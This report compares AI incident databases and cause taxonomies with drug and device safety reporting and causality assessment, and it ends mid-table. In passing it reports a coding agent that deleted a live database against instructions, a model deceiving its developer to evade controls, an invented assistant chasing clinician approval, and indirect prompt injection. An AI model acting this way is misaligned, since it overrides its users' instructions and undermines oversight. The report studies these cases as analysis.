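# Classifying AI incidents by cause: lessons from drug and medical device safety reporting

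## What counts as an incident, and what does it mean to name its cause?

Classifying AI incidents by cause means sorting harmful events involving artificial intelligence according to why they happened. The practice is new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) still described "AI incident" as an emerging term in 2024. Medicine has done a closely related task for much longer. Its global database of suspected drug harms dates from 1968, and regulators have spent decades deciding from incomplete reports whether a product hurt someone.

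Both fields collect reports after release because earlier testing can miss harms. Lakhan (2026) points out in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* that clinical trials enrol limited numbers of fairly similar patients for limited periods, so rare or delayed harms may appear only once a drug is in wide use. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) similarly argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in real use, and that private companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards.

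### The route of a medical report

If a patient in the United States develops a rash after starting a new tablet, the patient or the doctor can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, or to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that receives such a report must pass it on to the FDA as regulations specify, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from a US government research centre. Clinical reviewers at the FDA then evaluate the reports.

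The FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), a guidance document that adopts an international standard, sets a minimum of four items for a report: an event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Nobody has to show that the product caused the event. The guidance also distinguishes the primary source, who supplies the facts, from the sender, who gathers and transmits them. For example, if a nurse sees a patient's rash and a company forwards the nurse's account, the nurse is the primary source and the company is the sender.

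In this vocabulary, an adverse event is a harm that follows use of a medical product, whether or not the product caused it. An adverse reaction is an adverse event for which a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. A spontaneous report is one that somebody sends in after noticing a harm, as opposed to one that comes from systematic monitoring. For regulatory purposes, the guidance counts every event in a spontaneous report as an adverse reaction, even if the reporter gave no view about the cause, because it treats the act of reporting as a sign of suspicion. Records of adverse reactions can therefore include rashes that had nothing to do with the drug.

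Drug reporting also includes some near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The same guidance provides for reports of medication errors that never reached a patient.

Device reporting differs slightly because hospitals have their own duties. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a hospital must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A near miss, such as an infusion pump failing with no patient attached, can therefore require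 a report.

The FDA is combining the databases that receive these reports. It used to process about six million reports a year across seven databases. On 11 March 2026 it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it introduced as the replacement for FAERS, the drug database that older research refers to. AEMS also displays vaccine reports. MAUDE, the device database, was due to follow by the end of May, but the old system was still running well after that. In July the FDA's *MDR Data Files* still listed the move as a future change, and The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared on 18 August. The change affects where people look up reports but not what companies must submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

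These collections are very large. On the day AEMS opened, Lakhan counted 32.8 million reports on drugs and biologics (excluding vaccines), of which 48.8% were categorized as coming from health professionals and 48% from consumers. The dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions as health-professional reports, so the share that health professionals sent themselves is lower than 48.8%. The FDA also receives over two million device reports a year. The European Union keeps its own database, EudraVigilance, and the World Health Organization's global collection, VigiBase, held over 40 million case reports at the end of 2024.

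These figures count reports, which may not describe distinct events or harms that a product caused. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a member of the public all report the same device failure, the device files hold four records of it. The FDA warns users of AEMS that the patient's underlying disease or another drug may explain any given event, that a report reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions, and that reports can't be used to calculate how often a harm occurs. A medical report is the first step in investigating cause, and many reports never get past that step.

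### Who collects AI incidents

AI has nothing like this chain from hospital to manufacturer to regulator. Legal duties to report are recent and narrow, and most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from collections that depend heavily on news reports.

The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which indexes what it calls harms or near harms. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, which are filtered, and each accepted incident has one or more reports, commonly news articles. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) states that most of the top contributors come from civil society. On 21 September 2026, the highest incident number on the database's home page was 1697 and the highest report number was 7977. These numbers are labels, so the totals may differ somewhat. Even measured by reports, the database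 is thousands of times smaller than the drug databases.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes public submissions. Since 2023, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has instead crawled the web for media reports and classified what it finds. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies new labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database. It sorts them by type of risk and by a causal scheme based on whether a human or an AI acted, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

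The AI Incident Database includes a wide range of events, as two entries added in September 2026 show. In one, an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, reportedly put a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms into an Australian patient's record. In the other, a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The scribe made an error, but based on the entry, the plate reader may have worked as its makers intended, and the harm came from how the officer used it. An event's inclusion in the database therefore does not show much about its cause, and Wei and Heim judge that independent databases of this kind often lack the information needed to learn about safety from them.

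### Two definitions of an AI incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database covers any case in which an AI system is "implicated" in an "alleged" harm or near harm to people, property or the environment.

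The obvious difference is that the database includes near misses, while the OECD definition requires that harm has occurred. If an AI agent orders the deletion of a company's records and an engineer stops it in time, the database can list the event, but the OECD definition excludes it. AIAAIC's definition also includes near misses, since it covers events that potentially cause harm. Legislation differs on this too. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls.

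The definitions also differ in whether they require a causal link. The OECD's "leads to" asserts one, while the database's "alleged" and "implicated" require only that somebody suspects one. The database's definition is therefore close to that of a medical adverse reaction, where a reasonable possibility of a causal link is enough. The OECD's wording requires more, but its monitor works from press stories, which rarely establish that the AI system caused the harm. Neither definition covers the equivalent of medicine's plain adverse event, which would be a harm that followed the use of an AI system and that nobody has yet blamed on it. Medicine keeps that category because some products turn out to cause harms that no one suspected at first.

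Wei and Heim describe a sequence that shows where near misses fit. It starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. When the system interacts with the outside world, the flaw creates a situation in which something can go wrong. If something does go wrong, the result is either a near miss or a harm event. They count both as incidents, but not the hazard alone. In the deletion example, the agent's readiness to delete records without asking was a hazard from the day the company installed the agent, and it became an incident only when the agent gave the order.

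There is less agreement on what counts as *one* incident. A drug report describes an individual patient at a specific time, so a thousand patients with a rash should count as a thousand cases. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether to record one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model harms many people across separate deployments. Any figure for the share of AI incidents with a given cause therefore depends on how incidents are counted.

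### Four questions inside one word

Even when people agree that an incident occurred, "what caused it?" can mean several things. In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI assistant to draft prescriptions. One morning it drafts a prescription for an elderly patient with twice the right dose of a blood-pressure drug. A nurse approves the draft within seconds. That evening the patient faints and breaks a wrist. The patient had also been vomiting for two days, which can cause fainting on its own.

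Lawyers and epidemiologists use the term "general causation" for whether a product can cause a particular harm at all. Too much of a blood-pressure drug can make a person faint, and the clinic can test whether the assistant tends to double doses by running it on old records, without knowing anything about this patient.

The assistant's error may have caused the fall in this case. Whether it did is a question of specific causation, which depends on what would have happened without the error. If the patient was so dehydrated that they would have fainted even on the correct dose, the assistant made a serious error but did not cause the fall. The FDA's warning about underlying disease and other drugs applies to this step.

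If the dose contributed to the incident, the vomiting, the nurse's hurried approval and the clinic's failure to switch on the dose limit in its prescribing software may have too. Each is a contributing factor, one of several conditions that together produced the incident. Removing any one of them might have prevented the wrist injury, so an investigator looking for a single cause will stop at an arbitrary point.

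Responsibility depends on duties as well as events. If the vendor's contract required the clinic to switch on the dose limit, a court might hold the clinic liable, even though no one there chose the dose.

The answers to the four questions are therefore yes, perhaps, at least four things, and possibly the clinic. A database entry reading "cause: AI assistant" could be meant to answer any of them, but it would answer only one or two well. Keeping responsibility separate from the other questions also has a practical purpose. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine will not volunteer what they know. The FDA handles this problem partly by stating that a report is not an admission that the product caused the event.

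### Three causes within the AI system

If the clinic establishes that the doubled dose contributed to the fall, it still has to find out why the assistant doubled it. The rest of the discussion is about three possible explanations.

A failure is caused by a misaligned objective when the system competently pursues something its developer or user did not want. Here, the assistant might have learned to write whatever dose this clinic tends to accept because the developer rewarded it for drafts that clinicians approve without changes.

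In a capability failure, the system pursues the intended task but fails because it lacks the necessary knowledge, skill or reliability. For example, the assistant might have aimed for the right dose without knowing that this patient's weak kidneys called for half the usual amount.

An implementation bug is a fault in the code, configuration, infrastructure or data handling in or around the system that causes a failure. For example, the software that feeds patient records to the assistant might have sent the morning dose twice, causing the assistant to get the wrong total even though it added the two figures correctly.

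The repair is different for each explanation. If the cause is the misaligned objective, the developer has to change what training rewards and retrain the model. A capability failure is a reason to limit the assistant's use, for instance by not using it for patients with kidney disease until a better model is available. If the cause is the bug, an engineer has to fix the code that sends the records, and the model can stay as it is.

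A wrong label can lead to a repair that looks diligent but leaves the cause in place. Retraining the model does not fix software that sends every morning dose twice. If the assistant is seeking approval, excluding kidney patients leaves the same problem in everyone else's prescriptions. A more capable model may fill a gap in medical knowledge, but if the problem is the objective, the new model may only be better at getting its drafts approved. Yet under all three explanations, the nurse, the patient and any journalist who later covers the case would see the same prescription for twice the right dose.

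## What do AI incident databases record about causes today?

If a journalist reports the clinic's doubled prescription and a reader submits the article to the AI Incident Database, annotators can label the incident under three classification schemes, or taxonomies. The people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*.

One of the three, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies harm. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* extends CSET's categories to 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity. Under either scheme, the patient's broken wrist gets the same label whether the assistant was seeking approval, knew too little about kidney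 disease or received the morning dose twice. Harm labels can help people decide which incidents deserve attention first, but they don't show why the incidents happened.

### Goals, methods and failures

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) proposed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to infer technical causes from public reports. The first of its three layers covers the system's goal, meaning the task its owner uses it for, such as translation or face recognition. The second covers the methods and technologies behind the system, such as a type of neural network. The third covers technical causes of failure, such as concept drift, in which the world changes after training and the patterns a model learned no longer hold.

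Annotators mark each label "known" if they are almost certain of it, or "potential" if they think it probable. They attach supporting passages and comments explaining their reasoning. They can add a new label when an incident requires one.

Press reports nearly always reveal a system's goal, sometimes reveal its methods and seldom reveal why it failed. Annotators therefore work from the goal towards the failure, using older incidents as clues. Pittaras and McGregor illustrate this with incident 72, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them". The annotation has six steps:

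1. The annotator reads the reports and labels the goal "Translation".
2. A search for other translation incidents brings up incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated a phrase for "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
3. The annotator gathers what specialists know about translation models, including their weakness in languages with little training text.
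4. One article mentions that Facebook had switched to neural machine translation. With the earlier incidents as a guide, the annotator chooses the method labels "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which means learning what words mean from the words that appear around them.
5. The annotator searches again, this time for incidents that involve the same methods.
6. Another passage explains that Arabic's many dialects make it hard for translation software. Together with the earlier incidents and the specialists' knowledge, this leads to the failure labels "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

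The evidence gets weaker with each layer. Anyone can see that the system was translating, but the failure labels rest on a general remark about Arabic and a resemblance to other cases. One of the passages that Pittaras and McGregor highlight gives "a software malfunction" as the cause, which, taken literally, would suggest a bug. None of the six steps requires examining Facebook's system. Because the method draws on earlier incidents, a wrong label on one translation incident also makes the same wrong label more likely on the next.

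Pittaras and McGregor first applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The annotators, who were researchers and engineers with PhD-level expertise, gave each incident an average of 3.78 failure causes and marked 51% of their labels across all three layers as only "potential". Classifying an incident took 20 to 30 minutes if it needed new labels and three to five minutes if it didn't. By 2024 the scheme covered 188 of more than 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The database has since more than doubled, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that none of its taxonomies covered all of it.

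On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common label for known failures is "Generalization Failure" (68 incidents), followed by "Unsafe Exposure or Access" (47), "Lack of Transparency" (42), "Distributional Bias" (39) and "Misinformation Generation Hazard" (36). The most common labels for potential failures are "Limited Dataset" (26) and "Distributional Bias" (25). A limited dataset can cause an error, such as a wrong translation, whereas a lack of transparency more often explains why nobody could diagnose or fix the error.

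### Who acted, whether on purpose, and when

The MIT causal taxonomy is simpler, with one field each for entity (AI, human or other), intent and timing. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Its designers created these fields to sort published descriptions of AI risks, and others later applied them to incidents.

A language model assigns the labels. It summarizes the reports on an incident, chooses a value for each field and gives a short justification (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). This makes it possible to label far more incidents than under GMF. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a total of 1,600 for the MIT tracker.

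The model attributed 699 of the 988 incidents (71%) to AI and 281 (28%) to humans. It labelled 560 (57%) unintentional and 416 (42%) intentional. It classified 958 (97%) as occurring after deployment, so the timing field rarely distinguishes one incident from another. About half of the incidents in the tracker's larger collection are intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos.

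The 71% figure depends heavily on what counts as AI being the cause. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), two researchers read reports of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC repository. They found technical causes within the AI in 12%, developers' choices in 5%, and the actions or misunderstandings of people using AI in 34%. Besides using a different sample, they looked for errors or bias in the system, while the MIT field counts any harm that arises from an AI system's own decisions or actions.

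### Questions on reporting forms

A reporting form can put the question of cause to somebody who was involved. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out the OECD's proposed form, which has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting can tick several answers:

- direct cause, as when a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes
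- contributing factor
- failure to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions
- overreliance or intentional misuse
- human error by a developer, operator or user
- failure to comply with the law
- other

Optional items record any link between the incident and the training data, the model, improper use or interaction between several AI systems. There is also space for steps to reproduce the incident, which could help an investigator test competing explanations.

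Anyone can fill in the form, including the developer, a user or an affected person, and the answers may depend on that person's role in the incident. For the doubled prescription, the patient might tick "direct cause" while the assistant's vendor might tick "human error". Perset and colleagues acknowledge that getting information about causes from people with privileged access may require further guidelines.

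The European Commission's forms are for companies that do have such access. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases, according to Sidhu and colleagues. That may be too short to establish a cause, so the Commission spreads its questions over several reports. Sidhu and colleagues quote two early questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" In the draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), the provider first gives preliminary results and describes any further investigation it plans. It has to evaluate possible root causes only in the final report. The most capable general-purpose models have a separate form, which the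 Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

On the draft form, the provider describes the cause in its own words. It can explain a misaligned objective or a bug in full, but authorities can't count causes across reports until somebody classifies the answers. The provider is also investigating its own product, so it has a reason to favour the least damaging explanation. No one has published a tally of causes from either the OECD's form or the Commission's, or a test of whether two people would fill in either form the same way for the same incident.

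### A registry for AI agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower set of events but is meant to record more about how each one happened. Most of its 487 records concern AI agents, systems that can take actions through tools such as a web browser or command line. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation.

One field records the AI's causal role. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a human acted on the AI's output in 36. In the remaining two, someone only elicited a response. Another field classifies what triggered the event. Its eight categories include indirect prompt injection (an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads), conventional software vulnerabilities, and autonomous action with no adversary. Further fields cover the agent's autonomy, the safeguards around it, and whether anyone suffered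 real harm.

Real harm occurred in 184 records (38%). Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or reported before anyone was hurt. These proportions partly reflect who publishes, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a conflict of interest.

The 92 records classified as safety failures, in which no attacker triggered the event, are the most relevant to the three AI causes. In 87 of them, someone suffered a real consequence. For example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and despite repeated instructions not to make any. The agent may have put finishing its task ahead of its instructions, which would be a misaligned objective, or lost track of them, which would be a capability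 failure. A configuration mistake may also have given it access it should not have had. The registry has no field that separates these explanations, and the evidence needed to separate them is often missing. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how safeguards performed, and none of the records includes information about the agent's tool access.

### One prescription under six schemes

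The clinic's doubled prescription shows how much of the distinction each scheme can record. The table gives the labels an annotator would most likely choose if they somehow knew the true cause.

| Scheme | Assistant seeks approval (misaligned objective) | Assistant lacks knowledge of kidney disease (capability failure) | Software sends the morning dose twice (implementation bug) |
|---|---|---|---|
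| GMF | None of the most common labels fits, but an annotator could add one | "Limited Dataset" or "Generalization Failure" | None of the most common labels clearly fits, but an annotator could add one |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; intentional or unintentional | AI; unintentional | AI or human; unintentional |
| MIT domain taxonomy | AI pursuing its own goals | Lack of capability or robustness | Probably lack of capability or robustness |
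| OECD form | Direct cause or contributing factor; linked to the model | Direct cause or contributing factor; linked to the model or training data | Direct cause or contributing factor; perhaps human error |
| European Commission draft form | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Agent Incident Registry | Safety failure; human acted on output | Safety failure; human acted on output | Safety failure; human acted on output |

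GMF's goal field holds the task the clinic bought the assistant for, drafting prescriptions, so the entry would be the same even if the assistant had learned to seek approval. The intent field in the MIT causal taxonomy is ambiguous in this case, because the doubled dose might be an expected result of the assistant's goal and an unexpected result of the developer's goal. The OECD's optional items could help to identify a bug, since a reporter would leave the boxes for the model and training data blank, but a reporter who didn't know the cause would leave them blank too.

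MIT's other scheme, the domain taxonomy, separates misaligned objectives from capability failures most clearly. It sorts incidents by type of risk, with one category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values and another for AI that lacks capability or robustness. The language model put 253 of the 988 incidents in the capability category. Only eight other incidents fall under the same broad heading, so at most eight can be in the category for conflicting goals.

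The count of incidents attributed to misaligned objectives may be too low because each incident gets only one category. A system that discriminated because of a misaligned objective might appear only under discrimination. A wrong output described in a news report may also look like a lack of skill, even if a misaligned objective caused it.

### How far annotators agree

If two people label the same incident differently, a count of causes will depend on who did the labelling. Neither Pittaras and McGregor nor Paeth and colleagues give a figure for agreement on GMF labels. Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 of their records, but the reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no agreement statistic. Paeth and colleagues say that better definitions and examples reduced, but did not eliminate, the variation between annotators using CSET's harm taxonomy.

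The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of labelling agreement. Two experts separately labelled ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The team compared eight language models with that consensus. It measured agreement on ordered scales using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

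For the causal taxonomy, the team counted exact matches. Every model matched the consensus more often than the two experts had matched each other. This is easier than matching the consensus as often as an expert does. Suppose the experts agreed on 70% of labels, and the consensus matched each of them on half of the rest. Each expert would then match the consensus on 85% of labels. A model that matched it on 75% would exceed the experts' 70% agreement with each other but do worse than either expert.

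Counting exact matches also doesn't correct for chance. If incidents in general resemble the 988, a model that always answered "post-deployment" would get nearly a third of all the causal labels right. Ten incidents yield only 30 causal labels, and the team plans a larger study. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, average self-consistency across the five taxonomies ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

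The experts and the models could all agree on a cause and still be wrong, because they read the same reports and the experts were instructed to use nothing else. If a report attributed an incident to the wrong part of the system, they could all repeat the error.

### The limits of news reports

Reporters rarely have access to the system they are writing about. Paeth and colleagues, who work on the AI Incident Database, distinguish between information that is unavailable to outsiders and information that nobody can recover. A company may know how it configured a model but keep that private. In other cases, even the company may be unable to reconstruct what happened because the logs are inadequate or someone destroyed them. They also think it may be impossible to know for certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

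*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* reports that AI developers and the organizations using their systems seldom disclosed incidents themselves, so causes known only inside those organizations are missing or underrepresented in its results. Kumar and colleagues point out that a quotation from a news source establishes that the source made a claim, but not that every detail of the claim is true.

Some incidents, such as the police officer's use of the licence-plate reader, may involve no technical failure. Paeth and colleagues suggest leaving such incidents out of GMF. Any percentage calculated from GMF labels would then cover only incidents with a suspected technical failure.

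Paeth and colleagues support recording causes even when they are uncertain, and they note that aviation and cybersecurity have reporting systems despite similar gaps. They grade each label as "known" or "potential", so researchers can set the less certain labels aside and editors can upgrade or downgrade a label as evidence arrives.

Labelling causes as "known" or "potential" is better than recording a guess as fact, but its value depends on whether "known" labels are right more often than "potential" ones. Neither Pittaras and McGregor nor Paeth and colleagues test this, for example by comparing the labels with the findings of later official investigations. There is some reason to doubt the "known" labels. Annotators marked "Generalization Failure" as known in 68 incidents, yet confirming that a model failed to generalize usually requires some knowledge of its training data. Pittaras and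 McGregor let annotators choose the grade by overall judgement and set no minimum evidence for calling a cause "known".

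## How do drug safety assessors decide whether a drug caused a reaction?

Drug safety assessors make a structured judgement of how likely it is that a product caused the harm in a particular case, which they call causality assessment. Their grades show how sure they are of the cause, like the "known" and "potential" labels in the AI Incident Database, but most of the grades have written criteria and those labels do not. Causality assessment requires judgement because doctors have no good test for drug causation, as Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues (1986) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment*.

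In an invented example, a 45-year-old woman starts an antibiotic for a chest infection. On the sixth day, an itchy rash spreads over her chest and back, and a nurse examines it and writes a description. The woman stops the tablets, and the rash fades within four days. The package leaflet lists rash as a side effect. She has never taken this antibiotic before and does not take it again. However, a virus may have caused her infection, and some viruses also cause rashes.

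### Five kinds of evidence

*Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares ten published methods, all of which combine the same five kinds of evidence: timing, earlier knowledge of the reaction, alternative causes, whether the reaction eased after the drug was stopped (dechallenge), and whether it returned when the drug was given again (rechallenge).

Timing can rule out a drug more firmly than it can implicate one. If the rash had begun the day before the first tablet, the antibiotic could not have caused it. The antibiotic could have caused a rash that began on the sixth day, but an infection that was already under way may also explain it.

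Earlier knowledge means published reports of the reaction or a warning on the package leaflet. Using it makes familiar reactions easier to recognize, but it also makes assessors less likely to attribute the first cases of a previously undescribed reaction to the drug. Reporting systems exist partly to find those cases.

Assessors consider alternative causes, including the illness under treatment, other illnesses and other drugs. Finding none of these makes the drug a more likely cause, but how much more likely depends on how thoroughly doctors looked. For example, if a woman has a reaction while taking an antibiotic, negative tests for viruses strengthen the evidence that the antibiotic caused it, but without those tests a virus could still be the cause.

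Dechallenge means withdrawing a suspected cause to see whether the effect stops. The woman's rash faded after she stopped taking the antibiotic, which suggests the drug caused it, but a viral rash would probably have faded anyway. Dechallenge is more informative when the condition would otherwise have persisted.

Rechallenge means giving a patient the suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns. If it does (a positive rechallenge), that greatly strengthens the case that the drug caused the reaction, according to LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury caused by drugs. Doctors seldom have this evidence because it is hard to justify giving patients a drug again when it may have harmed them. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, searched roughly 1.48 million FDA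 reports from 2024 and found a positive rechallenge in 6,228, or 0.4%.

A positive rechallenge, in which a reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again, can still be misleading. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed when the dose of a diabetes drug went up, improved after stopping it, and got worse again when the dose returned to its earlier level. The break lasted two weeks, but the body takes about a week to clear half of the drug, so about a quarter of it was still in the patient's body. The physicians therefore treated the rechallenge as supporting evidence, not confirmation. Doctors can't return a patient to the exact state they were in before a reaction, as engineers sometimes can with software after an incident.

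### Expert judgement and the WHO-UMC categories

A 2008 review found 34 methods for assessing whether a drug caused a reaction and sorted them into three groups: expert judgement, algorithms and Bayesian calculation (cited in Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017, *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*).

In expert judgement, which specialists call global introspection, somebody with relevant experience reads the whole file and forms an opinion. The US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network uses a structured version, in which three experts independently read a summary of each case and choose one of five grades: definite (over 95% likely), very likely (75–95%), probable (50–75%), possible (25–50%) or unlikely (under 25%). If they disagree, they meet and settle on one grade. LiverTox adds that the experts may not call a case "probable" merely because they can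 think of no other explanation. If they suspect several drugs, the percentages can't add up to more than 100%.

The best-known written categories for expert judgement come from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), a Swedish centre that works with it on drug safety. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* describes the system as a practical tool that takes account of both the medical history and the quality of the documentation. *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol*, a plan for a clinical trial, sets out the six categories:

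| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease and other drugs can't explain the event; plausible response to withdrawal; a specific, recognized medical or pharmacological event; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease and other drugs are unlikely explanations; reasonable response to withdrawal; no need for rechallenge |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
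| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, though not impossible; disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining additional data |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

The antibiotic is a "possible" cause of the woman's rash, because a virus could also explain it. If a blood test makes the virus unlikely, the rating becomes "probable". While the test result is pending, "conditional" would be reasonable. If the report had contained only the words "rash, antibiotic", with no dates and no way to reach the sender, the right rating would have been "unassessable".

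The last two categories keep missing information separate from weak evidence. Grading a case "unassessable" is a judgement about the report, not a finding that the drug is an "unlikely" cause. However, Mouton and colleagues describe the guidelines as intentionally non-explicit, and two assessors could easily disagree over whether a virus is an "unlikely" explanation or one that "could" apply.

### The ten Naranjo questions

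Scoring algorithms replace some of that discretion with fixed questions. Claudio Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published the most widely used one in 1981. An assessor answers its ten questions with "yes", "no" or "don't know" and adds up the points. "Don't know" always scores zero. The last column gives the answers for the woman with the rash.

| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | The woman's rash |
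|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 2. Did the event start after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Don't know: 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | Yes: −1 |
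| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Don't know: 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 8. Did it get worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Don't know: 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
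| **Total** | | | **4** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The woman's rash is therefore graded "possible", as it was under WHO-UMC.

Her grade depends on question 5. According to the instructions in LiverTox, the answer is "no" only if a systematic and complete search has excluded other causes, and "don't know" if the search was incomplete or never done. If tests exclude the virus, her total rises to 7 and the antibiotic is a "probable" cause. If nobody investigates, the answer is "don't know" and her total is 5, which is also "probable". An assessor who never looked for other causes would therefore grade the antibiotic's role higher than one who found a plausible alternative.

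Missing information can also lower the score. With no rechallenge, placebo, drug level, change of dose or earlier reaction on record, the highest possible total is 7, so an ordinary case can't be rated "definite". However, when the causal link is well known and a rechallenge is impossible for clinical or ethical reasons, the instructions allow assessors to answer "yes" to the rechallenge question and add two points, even though no rechallenge took place.

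The scale's designers intended it for controlled trials of new drugs, which explains some of these features, including the question about placebos. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, point out that nobody had justified the scale's weights or cut-offs, in the original paper or afterwards.

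### A Bayesian calculation

Bayesian assessment uses the rules of probability to decide how much each piece of evidence should count. The assessor begins with prior odds, the odds that the drug was the cause before considering the details of the case. Each finding then contributes a likelihood ratio: the chance of seeing that finding if the drug was the cause, divided by the chance of seeing it if something else was. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds:

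posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratios for history, timing, features of the event, dechallenge and rechallenge

To apply this to the woman's rash, using invented numbers, suppose that 2% of patients like her get a rash from the antibiotic and 4% get one from a virus. The prior odds that the antibiotic rather than a virus caused her rash are then 2 to 4, or 0.5.

| Finding | Chance if the antibiotic caused the rash | Chance if a virus caused it | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far |
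|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the details | | | | 0.5 |
| History: no earlier use of this antibiotic | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Timing: started on days 5 to 7 | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| Features: itchy, on chest and back | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dechallenge: faded within four days | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 3.6 |

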